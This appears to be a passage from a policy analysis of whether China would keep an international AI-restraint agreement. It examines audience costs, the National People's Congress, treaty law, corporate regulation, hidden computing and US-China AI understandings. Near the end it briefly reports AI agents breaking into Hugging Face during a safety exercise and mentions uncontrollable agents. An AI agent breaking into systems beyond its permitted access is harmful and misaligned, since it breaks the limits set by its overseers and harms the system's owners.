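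These experiments measured disapproval, not whether it had consequences for leaders. Li and Chen also asked what people would do if a foreign policy displeased them. Two in five said they would do nothing, 17 per cent would complain on social media, 11 per cent would complain to the government and 2 per cent would protest. Li and Chen acknowledge that they do not know how leaders perceive or react to such disapproval.

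### How leaders can soften the blow

Chinese leaders have several ways to limit the disapproval they do face. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) described a hypothetical conflict with Japan to Chinese respondents in 2015 and tested what would make a retreat more acceptable. Their results suggest that leaders could reduce public pressure by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepting United Nations mediation, or stressing what a war would cost the economy. American military threats could increase that pressure. The study measured public opinion and did not test whether leaders suffer consequences for backing down.

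The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) reports a survey that supports the same conclusion. When respondents considered that sending troops might harm China's economy, support for doing so fell by 13 points in the dispute with Japan over the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands and by 14 points in the South China Sea.

These findings suggest that Chinese leaders could defend signing an AI agreement at home by presenting its limits as peaceful and good for the economy. But the public might not hold them to it. If leaders can persuade the public to accept a retreat, they can probably persuade it to accept a breach, which may be easier to defend. Quek and Johnston also note evidence that Chinese leaders prefer flexibility in a crisis, which they would give up by binding themselves on AI.

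*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in China on territorial disputes, one with an imaginary crisis and one that reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, as audience cost theory predicts, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. This suggests that wording matters. A promise to train no AI system above a stated size would give critics something to hold a leader to, whereas a promise to develop AI responsibly would leave him free to do almost anything.

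Weiss and Dafoe also found that people approved more of restraint when officials presented it as a way to future success. This could help a Chinese leader defend an AI agreement to nationalists at home. But foreigners would hear it too, and being told that China is holding back now to win later would do little to reassure them. Like the others, Weiss and Dafoe measured approval, not consequences for leaders.

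State media can also help the government win support when it changes its position. In *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing*, Pan, Shao and Xu showed people television news about issues on which the regime had substantially changed its position. The broadcasts moved viewers towards the new position on both foreign and domestic policy. This effect may have limits. *Twisted Tongue* (2025), based on a survey experiment in December 2022, as China was abandoning its COVID-19 controls, argues that softer propaganda can lose its persuasive power when it contradicts what people heard before. Unlike the end of those controls, however, a change in the rules for training AI systems would affect almost nobody's daily life, so most people would have no experience of their own to set against the official account.

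### Crowds, censors and guarded answers

Nationalist protest is the clearest way the Chinese public can pressure its leaders. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that leaders can make their position believable by allowing protests, because crowds are dangerous and hard to stop.

Suppose giving way to the United States in a dispute would do Beijing 4 units of harm and standing firm would do 6. Beijing would give way, and Washington would know it. If large crowds were already on the streets, giving way might turn them against the government, which could raise the harm from 4 to 9. Beijing would then stand firm. A government that cared little about the dispute would not have let the crowds gather, so Washington can infer from the protests that Beijing cares about it.

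Weiss compared two crises. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Beijing allowed students to march on the American embassy, where they threw stones. In April 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island and the Chinese pilot died, Beijing kept students off the streets. In Weiss's account, China's handling of the protests affected American officials' view of its resolve. Her evidence concerns what foreigners believed, not how many Chinese people disapproved of their government, and no Chinese leader lost power for giving way in either crisis.

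Beijing could hardly use the same method to support a promise of AI restraint. It would need crowds who would be furious if China built a more powerful system, but nationalists would more likely be angry that China had accepted limits at Washington's request. Weiss's other point, that stopping a protest can show that Beijing wants to settle, is more useful here. If nationalists attacked an AI agreement and the government silenced them, Washington would learn that Beijing valued the agreement enough to annoy its own supporters, but not whether Beijing would still value it five years later.

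Censorship also limits what the public can do about a breach. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors let through much criticism of leaders but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. A citizen might therefore complain that the government had broken its word, but would have trouble finding others who agreed. If the breach was secret, censors could delete foreign reports of it, and most people would never find out.

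Fear of the authorities affects survey answers too. Researchers can estimate how much by asking about a sensitive opinion indirectly. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, then ask each person only how many they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.5 on average and the second with 2.1, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has said so directly. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used this method in China and reported in 2019 that support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly.

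Guarded answers probably make the experiments on audience costs understate disapproval. If only three in four of those who disapprove are willing to say so, a true difference of 16 points between two groups will appear as 12. Weiss and Dafoe considered in an appendix whether self-censorship had reduced the effects they measured. But guarded answers could have inflated the 78 per cent who told Li and Chen that states must keep their promises, because the Chinese government says it always keeps its own, which makes this the patriotic answer too. Respondents were willing to criticise the government in an imaginary crisis, since 41 per cent of those in the first two waves disapproved of what it had done, but they might be more careful about a real one.

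Some evidence suggests that public pressure changes what officials do. *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers*, a working paper on how China's ventures abroad affect support for its leaders, cites several studies of this. In one, published in 2016, Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent county governments online requests for help with welfare payments. Counties were more likely to answer when the writer threatened to organise a protest or complain to higher officials. The study measured how officials behaved rather than what people said in a survey. But these were local officials who feared their superiors, and the leaders who would decide whether to break an AI agreement have no superiors to fear.

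### Would the public fear the technology itself?

People in China might object to a breach because they feared the AI system, regardless of their views on keeping promises. That fear would be a sounder basis for restraint than concern for China's reputation, because it would not depend on foreigners finding out about the breach.

The available surveys suggest that most Chinese people are not afraid of AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. But the question was about products, and someone who likes a translation app may still fear a system that could design weapons. In April 2023 the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing, led by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked several hundred Chinese people about a proposal to pause the training of systems more powerful than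 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. About a quarter supported the pause, while more than nine in ten wanted a framework of ethics, safety and governance for large models. The sample was small and unlikely to represent the country. The survey also predates the AI systems of 2026, which have given people much more to worry about.

### Officials and scientists who care about AI safety

Several government bodies share responsibility for AI, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews public chatbots before companies release them. Officials who ran inspections under an AI agreement would gain staff and influence that they would lose if it collapsed, so they would have a reason to defend it in internal arguments. But if the leaders decided to break the agreement, these officials would still report to them, and recent purges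 have shown officials that rank gives them little protection.

China's best-known advocates of AI safety work mostly in universities and research institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how they set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, think these experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks.

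Singer and colleagues found less evidence of influence at home. The association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, as the British and American institutes do, though some of its member organisations do. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, works on industrial policy and provides services to the arms industry, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to balance the members concerned with safety. They think the government's immediate priority is AI that promotes growth, and that it backs the association mainly because it wants a voice in international discussions. But they point to a speech by Xi as a sign that the association may be influencing the leadership.

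Academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership, and an adviser with access to Xi could persuade him not to break an agreement. But if he broke it anyway, the adviser would have no vote, budget or office with which to punish him, and might lose that access by complaining.

Two earlier cases suggest what Chinese scientists and doctors might do. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. More than a hundred Chinese scientists quickly condemned him in a joint statement, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. The scientists were willing to publicly defend a limit on research, and the state supported them, but the offender was one researcher whose work had embarrassed the government.

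In the other case, the government was the offender. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients with SARS, a deadly new lung disease, than the health ministry admitted. Foreign journalists published his account, and later that month the party removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. This shows that one insider can expose a secret and that officials can lose their posts for it. However, a data centre can stay hidden for much longer than a spreading disease. The top leaders also kept their posts, and the authorities detained Jiang the following year, after he had urged the party to reconsider its judgement of the 1989 protests. His treatment could deter an AI researcher from making a similar disclosure.

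### Companies and the armed forces

Chinese AI companies would be divided over a breach. Many would welcome it, because an agreement that limited training would stop them from building their best products. Others, especially those that sell abroad or need foreign chips, could lose a great deal if other countries responded with sanctions. AI companies can put their case to China's top leaders. Singer and colleagues note that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, met both Li Qiang and Xi soon after the company's R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025.

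However, access does not make it safe to disagree. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of his payments company, Ant Group. A company that publicly accused the government of breaking an AI agreement would take a greater risk than Ma did. Companies are more likely to warn privately that a breach would be expensive, and the force of that warning would depend on the sanctions foreign governments had threatened.

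The armed forces probably have the most to gain from a breach. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted that war would become "intelligentised", with AI playing a large part. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles by officers and defence experts in 2024 and found many doubts about whether military AI would be reliable and secure. But an officer who thinks today's systems are unreliable may simply want better ones, and developing those may take the kind of training that an agreement would forbid.

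The military would also be able to hide a forbidden project better than a university or a company could. Military laboratories are closed to journalists and most civilian officials, so the scientists and regulators most likely to object might not know the project existed. Some of the officers who did know would have careers that depended on its success. Since the purges, any of them who objected would also have to consider how an investigator might interpret the objection.

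## Would a law or a vote of the National People's Congress bind China's leaders?

An engineer or officer who objected to a forbidden AI project would be slightly safer if the project broke a published law, because he could say he was defending the law rather than criticising the leader. The National People's Congress (NPC) could pass such a law, and its Standing Committee could ratify an AI treaty. Most dictatorships have a legislature, and political scientists disagree about whether these bodies restrain the ruler or only other people.

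### Why dictators keep legislatures

*Cooperation, Cooptation, and Rebellion Under Dictatorships* (Gandhi and Przeworski 2006) models a dictator who may need other people's cooperation to produce wealth and may also face a rebellion. He can change policy to suit them or give them a share of the spoils. The more cooperation he needs, the more he concedes on policy and the less he shares the spoils. When rebellion is the greater danger, he does more of both. Gandhi and Przeworski assume that bargaining over policy requires a legislature and parties, and tested the model on all the dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 1996. On this account, a legislature is a sign that the ruler needs cooperation or fears rebellion, but its members may still be unable to stop him.

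Wright (2008) argues in *Do Authoritarian Institutions Constrain* that some legislatures bind the dictator. A dictator whose income depends on domestic investment sets up a binding legislature, because people will hold back their money unless something limits what he can confiscate. A dictator whose income comes from oil or minerals needs their money less, and uses a nonbinding legislature to bribe and split the opposition. Across 121 authoritarian regimes between 1950 and 2002, Wright found that binding legislatures were associated with faster growth and more domestic investment, and nonbinding ones with slower growth. China depends far more on investment than on oil, so by this reasoning its leaders have a motive to accept limits.

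But higher investment is only indirect evidence that a legislature restrains the ruler. *Unbundling the Relationship between Authoritarian Legislatures and Political Risk* (Jensen, Malesky and Weymouth 2013) looked for more direct evidence in ratings by insurers that cover companies against expropriation (seizure by the government). These ratings were no better in countries with multiparty legislatures, though shareholders there had better legal protection against company insiders. A summary of the work, *What good is a fake legislature*, adds that few investors in the survey data thought these legislatures lowered the risk to their projects, and that investors were more likely to think they raised it.

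Jensen and his colleagues explain this by treating the legislature as a place where business people bargain with one another. The ruler is happy to allow a rule that stops managers from cheating small shareholders, because it encourages investment and restrains the managers without limiting his own power.

In *Autocratic Legislatures and Expropriation Risk*, Wilson and Wright (2017) studied actual seizures, using oil nationalisations in a sample of autocracies. They found that legislatures were associated with a lower risk of expropriation in non-personalist dictatorships and a higher risk of nationalisation in personalist ones. This may explain why Jensen and his colleagues found no effect. If, to use invented numbers, a legislature cut the yearly risk of seizure from 4 to 2 per cent in half of all dictatorships and raised it from 4 to 6 per cent in the others, anyone who looked at them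 all together would find no difference.

The result for personalist regimes is the more worrying for China, given how far Xi Jinping has concentrated power. It doesn't show that legislatures cause seizures, since a personalist leader may use a legislature to give legal form to what he has already decided.

An institution restrains a ruler only if it shifts power to other people, and Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) explain in a review why this is hard to arrange. The ruler might let others control the agenda or give an outside body the means to enforce a deal, but where institutions are weak he can undo these concessions too. His partners could protect themselves with armed force of their own, but they could also use it to overthrow him, so he will agree to this only under narrow conditions. The NPC lacks this protection because it commands no armed force.

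There is little evidence that legislatures help autocrats keep promises even to their own insiders. Bryce Hecht's *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* (2025) describes the support for this idea as limited and attributes this to poor data. His *Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset* is meant to improve the data, and estimates legislatures' influence over policy and state resources for 6,814 country-years between 1946 and 2023. There is even less evidence that legislatures help autocrats keep promises to those with no seat in them, such as foreign governments.

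### How China joins a treaty and leaves one

Under China's constitution, the State Council negotiates treaties and the NPC Standing Committee decides whether to ratify the important ones. The state president then formally ratifies them. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, the agreements that must go to the Standing Committee include political treaties, treaties on borders and extradition, any agreement that conflicts with existing Chinese law, and any that the parties have agreed to ratify. Lesser agreements need only the approval of the State Council or a ministry.

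An AI agreement that admitted foreign inspectors would almost certainly have to go to the Standing Committee, because it would conflict with China's secrecy laws and perhaps with the Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids companies to hand data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An understanding that the two presidents announced after a summit, like the one on commercial hacking, would not have to go to the committee.

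The Standing Committee must also approve China's departure from any treaty that it ratified. On paper, this binds Chinese leaders more tightly than American practice binds presidents, who have left treaties without asking Congress. But the rule has made little difference in practice. In April 1979 the Standing Committee lawfully ended China's thirty-year alliance with the Soviet Union by voting not to extend it, but China's leaders had stopped keeping the treaty long before. By then the two countries had been enemies for well over a decade and had fought on their border in 1969.

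The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires China to carry out its treaties in good faith. It also puts foreign policy under the party's leadership and forbids applying a treaty in a way that harms China's sovereignty, security or public interest. Since the leaders decide what harms China's security, they could cite that last provision to stop applying an AI treaty without leaving it. This would not excuse them under international law, because China has joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which forbids states to use their own laws to justify breaking a treaty.

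### Refusals and delays

The full NPC has never voted down a proposal from the leadership. At its annual session in March 2026, every report and bill passed almost unanimously, according to figures in *NPC 2026* (Changhao, 2026). The government's work report received 2,759 votes in favour, one against and two abstentions. The Supreme People's Court's report drew the most opposition, with 44 votes against, compared with 605 in 2013.

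Delegates dissented more in earlier sessions. In 1992 about a third of them declined to support the Three Gorges Dam, which Premier Li Peng was championing, but the project still passed. In extremely rare cases, the Standing Committee has rejected a proposal. In April 1999 it voted down an amendment to the Highway Law that would have replaced road tolls with a fuel tax. The amendment got 77 votes, one short of the 78 it needed, and the committee passed a revised version that October.

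The political scientist Rory Truex found that 48 per cent of Chinese laws missed the period set for them in legislative plans, and about 12 per cent took more than ten years (article on legislative gridlock, abstract in NPC Observer, *Haste and Delay in the Chinese Legislative System*, 2018). He attributes the differences in timing to divisions within the ruling coalition and to sudden surges of public attention. His main case is the Food Safety Law, which the NPC Standing Committee passed in February 2009, a few months after contaminated milk powder had made hundreds of thousands of infants ill.

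A slow bill usually means that ministries or senior officials disagree about it, and the NPC is one of the places where they argue. The armed forces or the industry ministry could therefore hold up an AI treaty before China joined it. But once the leaders agree, the legislature can act quickly. In 2018 the NPC abolished the president's term limit two weeks after the party published the proposal. A vote to leave an AI treaty would probably go through just as easily.

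The Standing Committee has also left some treaties unratified for decades, including the nuclear test ban and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998. There is no sign that its members are defying the government. Leaving a treaty unratified lets the leaders take credit for signing it without being bound by all its terms.

### What deputies can influence

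In *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), Truex studied NPC deputies between 2008 and 2012, under Hu Jintao. He describes their role as "representation within bounds", in which the party encourages them to speak for the people of their area, but only on non-sensitive subjects.

Within those limits they have some effect. Truex studied a random sample of opinions that deputies had submitted to Hainan's provincial congress and found that roughly half appeared to have a tangible influence on policy. None of the Hainan proposals in his data called for political reform. Proposals by national deputies tended to match what people in their provinces cared about.

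The deputies behave this way because it pleases the party. Truex compared deputies with similar backgrounds and found that those who returned for the next NPC had published 20 to 50 per cent more proposals than those who did not. Each additional proposal seemed to raise a deputy's chance of returning by about 2 per cent. A seat can also be profitable. In a separate 2014 article, Truex estimated that companies whose chief executives sat in the NPC gained about 1.5 percentage points a year in additional stock returns.

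A deputy might therefore ask for better safety tests on chatbots, or for help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. But a deputy who asked whether the army was secretly breaking a treaty would risk his seat for the sake of a foreign government, on a subject far outside the bounds Truex describes. Truex's data come from a more relaxed period, so deputies would probably dare to ask less now.

### Whether a court could enforce a treaty

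Chinese courts apply some treaties, such as the United Nations convention on the international sale of goods, which judges use to settle disputes between Chinese and foreign companies. But the constitution does not make treaties in general part of domestic law, so a judge may be unable to apply a treaty until the legislature or a ministry has written its terms into Chinese rules.

Even then nobody could use the courts against the leadership. The 1989 law on suing government agencies bars courts from hearing cases about acts of state in defence or foreign affairs. It covers only government bodies, so nobody can use it to sue the Politburo or the Central Military Commission. Only the NPC and its Standing Committee can enforce the constitution, and no judge can strike down a law. Judges also answer to party committees. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told judges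 to resist judicial independence as an erroneous Western notion.

A court outside China may not help either. In 1996 the Standing Committee ratified the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provides for compulsory arbitration of some disputes. In July 2016 a tribunal under the convention ruled that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. Beijing had refused to take part, arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dispute was about sovereignty, and it declared the ruling null and void. China has usually complied more fully with WTO rulings, but a country that wins a WTO case can raise tariffs if the loser does not comply.

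The NPC does not always follow its own rules. One of its statutes requires it to promptly publish the reports that accompany new laws. Changhao notes that it had not yet released several of them after the March session, and that the delay will become harder to defend as lawful the longer it lasts. The matter is minor, but a lawyer who studies the NPC closely could only complain about it in a newsletter.

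### Rules that bind companies

Law works differently when the leaders use it to control other people. The government can order a Chinese company to do almost anything, with or without a vote of the NPC. Chinese law on AI has developed fastest in this area, as Jensen and his colleagues would expect.

China still has no general AI law. In 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). In March 2026 the NPC Standing Committee promised only further research on AI legislation, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). The same report announced plans for a law against cross-border corruption, which the Standing Committee had passed by 6 November. Delegates have repeatedly proposed an AI law, but NPC Observer's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025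 Legislative Proposals* lists it among the projects on which NPC committees had nothing significant to report.

The government became more eager to legislate later in 2026. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported that China intended to speed up its work on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a senior official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that it was accelerating legislation to cover AI models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*, a Vietnamese report of his remarks, describes a planned set of safety standards meant partly to prevent loss of control over powerful systems. Wang also promised companies a transition period and room to experiment, but gave no date for an AI law.

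Meanwhile ministries regulate AI through their own measures. The main ones in force in late 2026 include these.

| Measure | In force since | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register algorithms that could influence public opinion |
| Rules on synthetic media | January 2023 | Verify users' identities and mark altered images, sound and video |
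| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public; explain training data and algorithms to inspectors |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Put visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Pay higher penalties for violations |

*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang 2026) calls the Interim Measures China's primary regulation for generative AI. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent output that incites subversion or damages the national image. A central purpose was political control of what chatbots tell the public. The measures do not apply to companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A limit on training would have to cover that work, so Beijing could not carry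 out a restraint agreement by enforcing the measures more strictly.

Beijing has shown that it can write rules based on the size of AI models. In the autumn of 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft covers core technology for models that companies have trained on sensitive data and that either have at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, or rank among the world's ten best on certain measures. A ministry spokesperson said one aim was to keep AI under human control. The draft would require companies to get permission before sending such models abroad, but it would not stop them from building larger ones. Still, a government that can define a large model for export licences can define one for training licences, and its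 officials would learn which companies have such models.

Regulators also have stronger means than the fines in the law. The maximum fine under the amended Cybersecurity Law is 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of a large training run. But in July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York against officials' advice, the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove its app. Didi could not register new users for eighteen months, and in 2022 it paid a fine of 8 billion yuan. Regulators can also act without publishing anything. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market.

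Such instructions would help Beijing keep a promise quickly, since it could limit the supply of chips to any company that ignored the rules. But they would reassure foreigners less than a published law would, because outsiders might never see an instruction or learn that the regulator had withdrawn it.

### How companies and local governments could evade the rules

Even if Xi meant to keep an AI agreement, other people in China might break it. This has already happened with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It required China to stop producing CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that world emissions of the gas had been rising for several years. In a 2019 paper, Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern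 China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

Small factories were still using the gas because it was cheap and worked well. Beijing had little to gain from this and risked considerable embarrassment. It stepped up inspections after the first reports, and by 2019 emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level. The case suggests that China's government can make companies comply once it knows about a violation and wants to stop it. It also shows that foreign measurements may reveal violations that the government's own inspectors have missed or ignored.

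Local officials may help to hide a breach, because an AI company brings their city investment and prestige. In 2018 a court convicted sixteen people in Linfen, a coal city in Shanxi, of tampering with the national government's air-quality monitors. One was the former head of the city's environmental bureau. They had interfered with the monitors about a hundred times in a year, for instance by blocking the air intakes. Officials could tamper with a data centre's meters in similar ways, so an agreement that relied on such meters would need inspectors who did not report to the city.

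Higher authorities have formal power to annul local rules that conflict with national law, but *Understanding China's System for Addressing Legislative Conflicts* (2013) describes them as rarely if ever using it. Since 2017 an office of the NPC Standing Committee has reported on its reviews every year and has persuaded many local governments and ministries to change their rules, usually in private. This gives Beijing a better way to correct a province that writes a loophole into its own rules, but the office does not review the decisions of party leaders.

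Cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for hidden computing, because like AI it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. The Chinese government cracked down on it in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from over two-fifths that spring to zero in the summer, but was back to about a fifth by January 2022, apparently because miners were operating in secret. The estimate depends on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. Mining is also easier to spread across small sites than training a very large model, which works best with many thousands of closely connected chips. Hiding AI training would become easier if developers learned to train good models with fewer chips or across distant sites.

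A company could also train its model outside China. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained AI models on rented servers there to get round American limits on chips. The same method would get round a Chinese limit on training, unless Beijing's rules covered what its companies do abroad or the host country had also signed the agreement.

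For each of these problems Beijing has stronger means of control than most governments. It can send in its own inspectors and arrest executives without much concern for the courts. But foreigners can rely on these controls only while the leaders want them to work. Foreigners who find a violation may also be unable to tell whether Beijing ordered it, tolerated it or knew nothing about it, and a government that was cheating could blame a company or a city.

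### What ratification would tell a foreign government

The NPC Standing Committee has already ratified one agreement on AI. *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the committee approved the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The decision shows that the procedure works for AI agreements, but it is little evidence that China would keep a harder promise, because founding an organisation does not require a government to give up a technology it wants.

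If the National People's Congress Standing Committee ratified a real limit on AI, Washington would know that the top leaders had approved it, since the committee does not act on important matters without them. Ratification would also suggest that the ministries had settled their main disagreements, which is useful to know because a treaty that the armed forces opposed might fail when Beijing tried to carry it out.

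Ratification would reveal much less about whether the leaders were sincere. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that they mean to keep the treaty, and that sincere leaders would ratify it 95 per cent of the time and insincere ones 80 per cent of the time, because they give up so little by doing so. Ratification would then raise Washington's estimate that they are sincere from 50 to only about 54 per cent. If they signed the treaty and never ratified it, the estimate would fall to 20 per cent. Washington would learn more from a failure to ratify than from a vote in favour.

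Changes to China's own laws would be better evidence. Insincere leaders would be reluctant to write inspectors' access to military laboratories into the secrecy laws, because the inspectors might find what they were hiding. If 70 per cent of sincere leaders would do this and only 20 per cent of insincere ones, doing it would raise Washington's estimate of the probability that China's leaders are sincere from 50 to about 78 per cent. Foreign governments could also check whether the new rules covered research that companies never release to the public and data centres that they rent abroad. China did something similar for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It issued rules on dangerous chemicals in 1995, required companies to declare what they made, and has since received several hundred visits from international inspectors. But chemical weapons were of little value to China's armed forces by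 then, while advanced AI may be of great value.

Ratification would also make open withdrawal slightly slower and more visible, because the Standing Committee would have to vote again and normally meets every two months, though a secret breach would require no vote. The treaty could add a longer notice period, which would give other states time to respond.

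## What China has promised on AI, and how it compares with American promises

Neither the NPC nor the US Congress has voted on any of the AI understandings China and the United States have reached since 2024. Officials announced them after meetings between the two presidents, in separate accounts that do not always match. Most are agreements to talk, and only two limit what either government may do with AI. Those two concern weapons and war, and neither limits how powerful a system either country may build.

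| Date | What they announced | Form | Does it restrain AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met, and each government published its own account | Yes, for one use |
| July 2026 | AI should always stay under human control | Speech by Xi | No, it states an aim |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Separate written lists from the two governments | No, it commits them to talk |
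| September 2026 | Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance from the Cyberspace Administration | No, and it makes no promise to other states |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that AI makes | Television interview with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent | Yes, if Beijing accepts his account |

### Human control of weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, counts the affirmation among the signs that Beijing wants to cooperate. It is a promise of restraint because it rules out one use of AI. But it required little change,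 since Washington had adopted the same policy in 2022 and no leader has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. It also leaves both sides free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, so an officer with a few minutes to decide might have little to rely on except the machine's warning.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 would cover far more. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three versions from that interview. In the first, humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes. In the second, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In the third, nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The first would cover a drone that picks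 its own target, but the other two might not, since a single drone strike is hardly a major operation. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers even an officer who approves five hundred computer-chosen targets in an hour.

China has not confirmed any of these versions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should make sure AI always remains under human control, but mentions no agreement about military decisions. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. Since Xi has not publicly committed to the agreement, he would face no audience cost for ignoring it, and if a Chinese drone swarm attacked without human approval, Beijing could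 truthfully say it had never published a promise to prevent this.

Both armed forces also have reasons to want faster machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military hopes AI will let it decide and act before its opponents do. He fears that without clear rules on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure will simply accept what the machine recommends. In September the US defence chief, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Two Senate bills from June that would preserve human responsibility for AI in war have not passed, so the Shenzhen understanding has no more support in American law than in Chinese law.

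### A dialogue and a telephone line

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The two governments agreed to try again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They held the first new session in September, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

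Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the most formal text so far. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House used almost identical wording, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes, except that it wrote "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term, where China wrote "AI". The White House also announced that the two countries had agreed to use the new term. Beijing replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

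The disagreement is trivial in itself, but it shows that the two governments could describe the same meeting differently within a day. Liu points out in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that after the earlier May summit, both governments claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Such ambiguity is tolerable in a slogan, but in a limit on AI it would let each side accuse the other of breaking a rule that the other had never accepted.

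Neither government has said which incidents it would report. Bessent suggested that later talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, gave VOA the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. In a similar incident in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a safety exercise.

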